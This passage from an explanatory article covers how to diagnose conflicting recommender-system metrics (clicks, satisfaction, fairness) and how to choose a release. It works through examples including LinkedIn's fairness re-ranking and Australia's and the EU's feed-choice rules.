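The new version showed the links to 20 fewer people, who had seven sessions each. These people were below average in the group that saw the links and above average in the group that didn't, so both averages rose although nobody's behaviour changed. Analysts should define subgroups by something the new version can't affect, such as activity before the test, and check that each subgroup has the expected number of users in both versions. They should also choose the subgroups in advance, since someone who keeps dividing users will eventually find a significant effect by chance.

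When the subgroups are valid, they can reveal a problem hidden in the total. A Bing test of a new advertising algorithm raised revenue by 2.3% and seemed to reduce adverts per page by 0.6%. But adverts per page fell by 2.3% on pages that reloaded when users pressed the back button and rose by 0.3% on first views. Microsoft had wanted to keep the number of adverts roughly the same and gave more weight to first views, so it decided that the test had missed its goal.

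Reversals also affect fairness to items. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, compare two common ways to measure whether relevant items from two groups of makers get equal exposure. One compares the items within each user's recommendations and the other pools them across users. In this invented case, the figures are the chance that the system shows a relevant item:

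| | New makers | Established makers |
|---|---|---|
| To frequent users | 55% | 60% |
| To occasional users | 25% | 30% |
| Share of relevant cases that involve frequent users | 80% | 40% |
| Pooled | 49% | 42% |

New makers are behind by 5 points among both frequent and infrequent users, but ahead by 7 points when the two groups are pooled. The reversal occurs because their items mostly suit frequent users, whose tastes the system predicts more accurately. The pooled gap can also arise because items that suit users with broad interests compete with more relevant items for the same recommendation slots.

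Prost and colleagues separate these effects by reweighting the data so that each kind of user counts equally for both groups. In the example, new makers then have 40% and established makers 45%. Across 160 simulations, the pooled gap differed from the gap within users' recommendations by 4.0 points on average, while the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9. In a real recommender, reweighting changed which group was ahead.

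If the gap disappears after reweighting, the system treats the items equally for similar users. The makers may still have a complaint, because they lose exposure when the system serves their audience badly. The platform should report the gap before and after reweighting and improve recommendations for that audience. Boosting the makers' items everywhere would not improve those recommendations.

### Step 4: Selection among shown items

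As noted earlier, a ranking that penalizes low quality can create a negative correlation between engagement and quality in the impression logs. For example, suppose a catalogue has 400 candidates, and the system shows low-quality items only if they are highly engaging:

| | Candidates | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, highly engaging | 100 | 100 |
| High quality, less engaging | 100 | 100 |
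| Low quality, highly engaging | 100 | 100 |
| Low quality, less engaging | 100 | 0 |

Among the candidate items, half of the good ones and half of the bad ones are highly engaging, so the correlation between quality and engagement is zero. Among the items users see, half of the good ones but all of the bad ones are highly engaging, so the correlation is −0.5. Cunningham raises this problem about a leaked 2019 Facebook analysis, in which low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement. It is unclear whether the analysis covered all available posts or only the posts that people saw.

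Calculating the correlation for all eligible candidates shows where the conflict comes from. If only shown items have ratings, raters can score a random sample of the rest. If the correlation is negative only among shown items, the filter causes it. If it is also negative among all candidates, the conflict is in the catalogue, and the platform needs either better items or a decision about priorities.

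If satisfaction fell among randomly assigned users in an A/B test, that result holds regardless of the correlation between items. The correlation helps predict whether a different version could avoid the fall.

### Step 5: Time

The classic warning against short-run metrics is a Bing experiment, described by Kohavi and colleagues, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first results were useless, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were relatively more relevant. Bing's executives tracked progress by its share of queries and its revenue. If the company had judged experiments by these metrics, it would have had a reason to make its search results worse.

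Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The test fixes the number of users, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. More queries per session may mean that people can't find what they want, while more sessions per user means that they choose to come back more often. For example, if sessions per user fall from 10 to 9.8 and queries per session rise from 2.0 to 2.3, total queries rise by 13% although people return less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main success metric. Similarly, users of a recommender may scroll through more items because none of them is worth watching, and its operators may mistake this for success.

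Running the test longer hardly narrows the confidence interval for sessions per user, because differences between users grow as fast as the data accumulate. To detect a small change in this metric, a platform needs more users in the test each day.

Novelty can also inflate early results. A message in Microsoft's Edge browser encouraged people to add a favourite site to the new tab page, and clicks on that part of the page rose by 2.07% over four weeks. When Dmitriev and colleagues analysed the visits separately, they found that clicks rose sharply during the visit when the message appeared but did not change significantly afterwards. To check for this, platforms can plot the effect by day or by visit, or look only at users who joined during the test and never knew the old version.

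However, most apparent trends in the first days are noise. In a 21-day test of a change with no effect, the estimate after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end. The estimate drifts towards zero as more data arrive, which looks as if users were getting used to the change. Kohavi and colleagues couldn't find any experiment at Microsoft in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change. Their finding is less reassuring about slow losses of trust, since Facebook's test with fewer quality terms took much longer than a normal A/B test to show a loss of activity.

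The effects of a bad experience can also outlast a test. After a bug gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience, their use of the service still hadn't fully recovered three months later. If a platform uses the same group in its next test, it may mistake the bug's lingering effects for effects of the new version. It can prevent this by randomly reassigning users before each test.

Feedback loops may take many rounds of retraining to appear, so researchers often simulate them. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) tested eight algorithms and a simple list of popular items on four datasets. In each of 50 rounds, every simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and rated it about 4 out of 5. The algorithms then retrained on the larger dataset.

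Accuracy tended to rise, but recommendations became more concentrated under almost every algorithm. EASE and SLIM, two of the more accurate algorithms, could end up covering less of the catalogue than they did at the start. The rise in accuracy is partly circular, because the test data included choices from the algorithms' own lists. In the data from the review site Epinions, users began with about 35 ratings each, so after 50 rounds about 59% of the ratings came from the simulation. Measured accuracy can rise in the same way on a live platform that keeps retraining and testing on its own logs, even if it serves users no better.

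Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two re-rankers. One promotes less popular items, and the other matches the popularity of recommended items to that of the user's past choices. On a large set of film ratings, both reduced popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds, but only with weights of 0.6 or 0.8 out of 1. On the much sparser Epinions data, they often had little effect. So a fairness gain can last, but a platform can't assume it will on its own data. The simulated users ignored the order of the list and couldn't leave the service, so the study can't show whether the re-rankers would make users leave.

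### Step 6: Tampering

To check for fake clicks, the platform recalculates the metrics for accounts it has good reason to trust, such as those with a long history and a verified purchase. It should choose these accounts using data from before the test, then compare those that got the new version with those that got the old one. If the rise in CTR disappears, fake clicks may explain it, as in the earlier example, where bots turned a real fall of 4% into a measured rise of 25%. But trusted users may also respond differently from newcomers, so the platform should look at what the other accounts clicked on before it blames bots.

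*Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* lists ignoring robots among the common mistakes, but removing them carelessly can also distort results. When MSN raised the number of slides on its homepage from 12 to 16, engagement seemed to fall significantly. A sample ratio mismatch revealed a problem, which Dmitriev and colleagues traced to the bot filter. The extra slides had made some real people so active that the filter classed them as bots and removed them. With a corrected filter, the test showed a large increase in engagement.

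The platform then retrains the model without the suspect accounts' data and compares it with the original on a test set of trusted users only. It also trains a model without the data from an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary accounts, because removing any data can change the results. Each model needs several training runs, which Wang and Ge's study of attacks on fairness lacked. If removing the suspect accounts changes the metrics more than removing the random ones does, the suspect accounts were influencing the recommendations. If removing the suspect accounts makes no difference, tampering is an unlikely cause, unless the filter missed the fake accounts.

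If the metrics still conflict after all six checks, the platform can treat the conflict as a real trade-off between the two versions. A version it hasn't tried may still beat both, since both may fall short of the frontier.

### What each combination suggests

The table covers the eight possible combinations. Fairness goes up when a gap between groups narrows or exposure becomes more equal. Noise can produce any combination, so the tests apply only to changes that have passed the first check.

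| CTR | Quality | Fairness | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | A better model, or dissatisfied users who left | Count clicks and returning users per assigned user |
| Up | Up | Down | Gains mainly for the majority, or more exposure for hits | Compare accuracy in each group and exposure for each maker |
| Up | Down | Up | Clickbait from small makers, or bots that promote obscure items | Recalculate CTR and exposure without suspect accounts |
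| Up | Down | Down | Clickbait from large makers, or fake clicks on a few items | Retrain without suspect data and compare on trusted users |
| Down | Up | Up | Less clickbait, or many extra impressions | Compare clicks and impressions per user |
| Down | Up | Down | A shift to safe, well-known items, or fewer survey answers from dissatisfied groups | Apply the old mix of users to the survey answers |
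| Down | Down | Up | Too strong a fairness rule, or worse service for the group that was ahead | Lower the rule's weight and compare each group's accuracy |
| Down | Down | Down | A bug, lost data or an attack on the whole system | Restore the old model, then retrain it on an older log |

### One case through all six steps

A video service tests a new ranking model on one million users and keeps another million on the old one. After two weeks, CTR has risen 8%, from 5.0% to 5.4%. The share of surveyed users who call a video worth their time has fallen from 60.0% to 55.3%. The satisfaction gap between regular and occasional users has narrowed from 25 points to 23. The service seems to have traded almost 5 points of quality for more clicks and greater fairness.

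**Noise.** The service named these three decision metrics before the test, so each needs a p-value below 1.7%. All three meet that threshold. The intervals are 7.5% to 8.5% for the rise in CTR, 4.0 to 5.3 points for the fall in satisfaction and 0.5 to 3.5 points for the narrowing of the gap. Of 17 other metrics, only the number of shares has a p-value below 5%. If the 17 metrics are independent and the change affects none of them, there is still a 58% chance that at least one will have a p-value that low, so the service will check shares in its next test.

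**Denominators and composition.** Impressions per user have risen from 20 to 21 and clicks per user from 1.00 to 1.13, so CTR didn't rise just because the service showed less. The survey answers are a different matter:

| | Old model: answers | Satisfied | New model: answers | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 32,000 | 65% | 32,000 | 63% |
| Occasional users | 8,000 | 40% | 16,000 | 40% |
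| Everyone | 40,000 | 60% | 48,000 | 55.3% |

Occasional users visited more often with the new model and gave twice as many answers. With the old mix of 80% regular and 20% occasional users, satisfaction with the new model would be 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 40% = 58.4%. Satisfaction therefore fell by 1.6 points at a constant mix, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.3. The other 3.1 points of the measured fall came from the change in who answered.

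Satisfaction fell by 2 points among regular users and didn't change among occasional users. The gap between the groups narrowed only because regular users, who had been more satisfied, became less so. The service defined regular users by their activity before the test, so the new model couldn't move people between the groups.

**Selection.** Predicted clicks and predicted satisfaction have a correlation of −0.4 among the videos users saw, but +0.1 among all eligible candidates. Regular users are still less satisfied, but the catalogue has enough videos that are both appealing and worthwhile for different weights to do better.

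The service extends the test to eight weeks. By the last week, CTR is only 5% higher with the new model, down from 8%. The rise is the same among people who have just joined, so novelty probably explains the other 3 points. Satisfaction at the old mix is still 1.6 points lower. The change in the share of users who return after four weeks is between −0.2 and +0.1 points, which rules out a large effect on retention so far but not a small loss.

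**Tampering.** The service separates clicks by suspect accounts in the last week, when both models had the same number of impressions:

| | Impressions per model | Clicks, old model | Clicks, new model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 525,000 | 5.0% |
| Suspect accounts | 100,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 150% |
| Other accounts | 9,900,000 | 490,000 | 500,000 | 2.0% |

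Suspect accounts with 1% of the impressions produced three fifths of the extra clicks. The service then retrains the new model on three versions of the log and tests it on trusted users. Over five training runs, NDCG averages 0.300 with the full log, 0.306 with the suspect accounts removed, and 0.299 with the same number of ordinary accounts removed instead. Runs on the same data differ by only about 0.001, so the suspect accounts were making the recommendations worse.

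The service trains both models on the clean log and runs the A/B test again. Among accounts it doesn't suspect, CTR is 3% higher with the new model. Satisfaction at the old mix is 1.0 point lower, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The gap between regular and occasional users narrows by 1.3 points, but the interval includes zero. A trade-off remains, but it is much smaller than it seemed after two weeks, and there is no longer clear evidence that fairness changed.

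### What the procedure cannot settle

The six checks can't determine whether 3% more clicks are worth losing a point of satisfaction. They also can't detect changes that affect both groups equally, such as extra clickbait that creators make in response to a new ranking. Organized readers with long histories would pass every test for trusted accounts.

An analyst who likes the new model can also misuse this procedure, at any step, to explain away a bad result by choosing a convenient subgroup or a stricter bot filter. Platforms can limit this by writing down the subgroups, filters and thresholds before the test, and by applying the same checks to good results. In the invented case, the checks reduced the estimated fall in satisfaction from 4.7 points to 1.0, but also the estimated rise in CTR from 8% to 3%.

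## Deciding which recommender to release

The video service now knows that its new model, A, brings 3% more clicks and costs 1 point of satisfaction. Before deciding, it tests another version, B, which gives predicted satisfaction more weight in the ranking score. It also checks how much exposure new makers get:

| | Current model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 5.00% | 5.15% (+3%) | 5.05% (+1%) |
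| Satisfaction | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| Interval for the change in satisfaction | | −1.7 to −0.3 points | −0.2 to +1.2 points |
| New makers' share of impressions | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Three common decision rules give three different answers:

| Rule | The service's settings | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 point of satisfaction is worth 1% of clicks, and 1 point of new makers' exposure is worth 0.25% | A |
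| Guardrail metrics | Satisfaction may fall by at most 1.5 points and new makers' exposure by at most 1 point | Neither |
| Highest CTR above a floor | Satisfaction must be at least 59.5% | B |

### How the three rules work

A weighted sum converts every change into the same unit and adds the results:

model A: 3 − 1 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.0

model B: 1 + 1 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.0

Model A scores higher than model B only if a point of satisfaction is worth less than about 1.67% of clicks. At 2%, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.5. Managers can therefore get the model they prefer by adjusting this exchange rate, so they should set it before they see the results. If the aim is retention, long experiments can help to estimate the rate.

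Guardrails limit the loss on each metric separately. Under the rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, a version must significantly improve at least one success metric and be significantly "non-inferior" on every guardrail metric, meaning that the data rule out a loss larger than the limit. Model A's estimated loss of 1.0 point is within the limit of 1.5, but A fails because the true loss could be as large as 1.7. A failed guardrail can mean that the test was too small, since with four times as many users, A's interval would shrink to between 0.65 and 1.35 points if the estimate stayed the same, and A would pass. Model B fails because new makers lose 2 points of exposure.

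Under the floor rule, the service releases the version with the highest CTR among those whose satisfaction meets a set floor. A floor of 59.5% excludes A, but with a floor of 58.5% the service would release A. The rule doesn't account for new makers unless the service adds a second floor for them.

Each rule has a weakness that the others avoid. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in clicks outweigh any harm. With these settings, a version with 20% more clicks and 15 points less satisfaction would score 5 and beat both models. Guardrails would reject that version, but they compare each version with the one before, so small losses can add up. Five releases that each lower satisfaction by 1 point could all pass in large enough tests and take it from 60% to 55%. An absolute floor prevents this, and a holdback would reveal the total loss. But a floor can make a tiny difference decisive, rejecting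 a version with 59.4% satisfaction and 10% more clicks in favour of one with 59.5% and 1% more.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a balanced version, whatever the weights. Suppose three versions improve two metrics by (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). With a weight of 1 on the first metric and w on the second, they score 4, 4w and 1.5 + 1.5w. The balanced version beats the first only if w is above 1.67 and the second only if w is below 0.6, so it never has the highest score. It is selected if the team instead maximizes the first metric among versions that improve the second by at least 1.

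A sensible approach is to use guardrails for harms that no gain in clicks should justify, and a weighted sum to choose among the versions that pass. Distance to Pareto Frontier is another way to choose a balance, but so far it has only been used offline. No version passes the guardrails yet. B is the easier model to fix, because its only failure is that new makers lose 2 points of exposure.

### Changing the weights or re-ranking the list

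The service could add a bonus for new makers' items to B's ranking score. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the largest platforms rank by a weighted sum of predictions because engineers can easily interpret and adjust it. Engineers usually tune the weights by trial and error or with an automated search, using live tests. Changing a weight doesn't require retraining the models, but it doesn't guarantee any particular result. A bonus that gives new makers 20% of impressions this week may give them 17% next week, after the catalogue changes.

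Re-ranking rearranges the finished list to meet a target. Nehzati (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study on Recommender Systems and Fairness Aware Models*, notes that it works on top of an existing recommender without retraining but can only use the items and scores it receives. For example, if the earlier stages supply only two items by new makers, a re-ranker cannot show four. Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss acts earlier, but engineers have to change the model, and tuning it can take substantial resources.

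### LinkedIn's re-ranking, step by step

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool that employers use to find job candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn re-ranked the results of each search to match the proportions of women and men among all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those candidates are women, about 40% of the top results should be women, however far down the recruiter reads.

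For a group with a target share of p, the top k positions must include at least p × k members, rounded down, and should include at most p × k, rounded up. The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top:

1. Sort the candidates in each group by their score.
2. For the next position, calculate each group's minimum and maximum.
3. If any group is below its minimum, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are.
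4. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are below their maximum.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is full.

Suppose the target is 40% women and 60% men. The best men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and the best women score 0.80 and 0.78. Ranking by score alone would fill the top five places with men. DetGreedy does this instead:

| Position | Minimum (women, men) | Maximum (women, men) | Already placed (women, men) | Choice |
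|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | Man, 0.90 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | Woman, 0.78 |

The average score of the top five falls by 3%, from 0.902 to 0.872. Women get two of the five places, which meets the target, but the algorithm ranks them as low as the minimum allows. Under NDCG's position discount, they get only 30% of the exposure, which would miss the same target for exposure.

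With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, DetGreedy can fail because two groups may need the same position to reach their minimums. Geyik and colleagues designed three alternatives that plan further ahead. In simulations, these met the minimums more reliably, but DetGreedy kept more of the high-scoring candidates near the top. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy. Geyik and colleagues proved that it always works for up to three groups if each has enough candidates.

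### The live test in 2018

LinkedIn tested the re-ranker for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The researchers also measured skew:

skew = ln(share of the top results ÷ target share)

A skew of 0 means that a group has exactly its target share. For the worse-represented gender in the top 100, the average skew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which corresponds to a typical rise from about 77% of the target share to 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates answered positively did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked results to all its recruiters.

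This is good evidence that a platform can change whom it shows without losing business, but weaker evidence of fairer hiring, because the re-ranker enforces the same rule that defines a representative search. The published results don't break down the messages by gender, so recruiters may have kept contacting the same people. The target also depends on who meets the search criteria. If a recruiter requires ten years of unbroken employment, the search excludes parents who took a break, and its results can still count as perfectly representative.

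The small loss may also be specific to this kind of search. Everyone in the pool met the recruiter's criteria, so many candidates may have been about equally suitable.

### Costs and gains in 2025 and 2026

Re-ranking can reduce relevance much more when it promotes items that few users want. In the 2025 tests by Rampisela and colleagues, for example, it halved one model's NDCG on Last.fm.

The trade-off was smaller in Meta's live tests in 2025 and 2026, where adjusting ranking scores with survey predictions improved users' feedback without a measurable loss of engagement. This doesn't show that adjusting scores is generally better than re-ranking, because Meta was trying to please viewers, while Rampisela and colleagues were trying to spread exposure among items. Nehzati similarly complains that trade-offs are hard to compare across the research literature, because papers use different datasets,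 base models and definitions of fairness.

Nehzati also describes newer re-rankers that try to reduce the accuracy lost to fairness. ElasticRank treats this loss as a tax on users and makes its changes where the tax is lowest. BankFair deals with days when traffic is low. Suppose a platform guarantees 100 makers 1,000 impressions each per day. On a day with a million impressions, the guarantee takes up 10% of them, but on a day with 200,000 it takes up half, and users see many items they don't want. BankFair gives makers more exposure on busy days and less on quiet ones, so that they get their minimum over a longer period.

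For the video service, suppose adding a re-ranker to B restores new makers' share of impressions to 20%, and a new test shows a significant 0.8% rise in CTR and no loss of satisfaction. This version passes both guardrails, so the service can release it. A still has a higher weighted sum, but under the combined rule it isn't eligible until a larger test rules out a loss of more than 1.5 points.

### Why fair models can make an unfair system

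A platform might check each of its models for fairness and still serve one group badly, because users see the combined output of several models. Hsu and colleagues study job recommendations in which one model predicts clicks and another predicts applications. Some users may want to browse attractive jobs, while others want jobs they could realistically get.

Suppose a majority of 80% values clicks at 0.8 and applications at 0.2, and a minority values them the other way round. The system can show one of two jobs, and both models' predictions are exactly right for both groups:

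| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous job | 50% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.372 |
| Suitable job | 20% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.232 |

If the platform uses one set of weights for everyone, it gets the highest average value by showing all users the glamorous job. The minority then gets 0.18 instead of the 0.28 it could have, although an audit of either model would find nothing wrong. Separate weights for each group would solve the problem in this example, but platforms generally avoid them because treating people differently by gender or ethnicity can itself be discrimination.

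Hsu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between otherwise similar users in the two groups. The first of its three parts is the models' errors multiplied by the difference between the groups' preferences. The other two are the distances between the platform's weights and each group's preferences. More accurate models reduce only the first part.

The retrieval stage can cause a gap that no later stage can close. Engineers often build it to find items that people will click on, and a separate team may run it. If it never fetches the suitable job, the minority stays at 0.18 whatever the ranking weights are. Rules at the end of the process can also undo earlier fairness adjustments. LinkedIn removes candidates who work at the recruiter's own company after its models have scored everyone, which is one reason Geyik and colleagues recommend making the fairness adjustment last.

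### Testing the whole system

The alternative is to measure what each group finally gets, and to tune the weights on that. Hsu and colleagues treat the recommender as a closed box. They try a set of weights, measure the average value to users and how equally the groups share it, and fit a statistical model to the results so far. The model then suggests the weights most likely to push the Pareto frontier outwards. For k groups, the equality score is:

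equality = 1 − k ÷ (k − 1) × Σ (group's share of the total − 1 ÷ k)²

Here a group's share is its average value divided by the sum of the groups' averages, and a score of 1 means all groups do equally well. The glamorous job scores 0.84 and the suitable job 0.99, so choosing between them means trading average value against equality. The method finds such options, but someone still has to choose one.

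In simulations on four datasets, the method found more equal results, by a statistically significant margin, than either random weights or a search for the highest average value. On electronics data, its average value was slightly lower than that of random weights. Hsu and colleagues invented the groups' preferences and treated each visit as separate, so the simulations don't account for users who quit after bad recommendations. They also measured fairness only to users, not to the makers of items.

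A platform can locate a problem more easily by recording each group's share of items after every stage. If new makers supply 25% of eligible items, 24% of those retrieved and 18% of those shown, most of the loss happens in ranking, and changing the retrieval stage would hardly help.

### Platforms and users

Platforms claim the right to choose the balance, arguing that they lose users if they choose badly. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, make this case in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. They argue that a company that wants to last has to look beyond engagement, and that Instagram refuses to recommend some sensational or misleading posts however much engagement those posts get. They also say that Instagram introduced its ranked feed because people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including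 almost half of those from close connections.

The figure on missed posts is a good argument for some kind of ranking, since people who can't read everything would rather miss a brand's post than a friend's. It doesn't favour ranking by predicted engagement over other methods. The retention argument is sound when users notice that a feed is bad for them and leave, but it fails when they stay out of habit or when the harm falls on people who don't use the service.

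Users can make part of the decision themselves by hiding posts or switching to another feed, but few do, so nearly everyone gets the platform's default. The ADM+S Centre, a research group in Australia, points to a more ambitious model on the social network Bluesky, where users can choose among feeds made by different people. A university could run a feed that highlights research, and a news organization could run one that favours verified reporting. This separates running the network from ranking its posts, though whoever makes each feed still has to balance clicks against quality.

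Arcamona and colleagues report the objection that individual controls can't solve social problems. Someone who prefers a feed full of false stories can choose one, and research suggests that chronological feeds can show people more content from untrustworthy sources.

### Australia's feed law

Australia's government published a draft online safety law on 8 September 2026 and took comments until 22 September (Australian Government, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, 2026). Under the draft, platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one with personalized recommendations or one with the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026).

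The choice determines only which accounts the posts come from, though people often describe it as a right to a chronological feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that it leaves open how the platform orders those posts. A platform might therefore still rank friends' posts by predicted clicks, unless the detailed rules forbid it. The main change is that the choice should last. Many apps already have a feed of followed accounts but return users to recommendations at the next visit.

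Parliament passed the law on 25 November. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and in return let people sue platforms that breach their duty of care. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The wider duty takes effect after 12 months. The communications minister can decide which services must offer the feed choice and how the controls work, and the government has been consulting on those rules.

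The law has drawn objections from several sides:

- Meta and other platforms say that people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but always engage less with them, as Instagram's head also argued in September. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, replies that less scrolling is bad for the platforms' revenue but may be good for society.
- The opposition Coalition objects to the minister's powers. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* warns of political control over lawful speech and news. The government's answer is that the feed choice gives control to users, not to itself.
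- Most experts wanted a stronger rule, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. They would have made the feed without recommendations the default, so that users would have to ask for the algorithm.

The platforms' point about engagement is probably right, but it doesn't show whether users are better off, because engagement is the measure in dispute. The experts' point matters more in practice, because most people keep the default. The law takes a middle course by requiring that everyone be asked, so its effect will depend heavily on how the question is displayed. A large "Keep my personalized feed" button beside a small grey link would produce a different result from two equally prominent buttons.

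### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms which main factors determine their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). These platforms also have to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society, including risks from recommendations. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

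The European option must not rely on profiling, while the Australian one must be a feed of followed accounts. A list of the most popular posts in the country can meet the European requirement because it is the same for everyone, but it doesn't meet the Australian one because many of the posts are from strangers. A feed of friends' posts ranked by predicted clicks has the right accounts for Australia, but it relies on profiling. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the simplest way for a platform to satisfy both requirements.

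Neither option changes anything for people who keep personalized recommendations. The duties to reduce risk matter more for them, because a platform that repeatedly recommends eating-disorder videos to a teenager can't defend itself by pointing out that users can turn personalization off. These duties require a platform to limit certain harms, but they don't specify how many clicks it should give up for a one-point gain in satisfaction or a fairer share of exposure.
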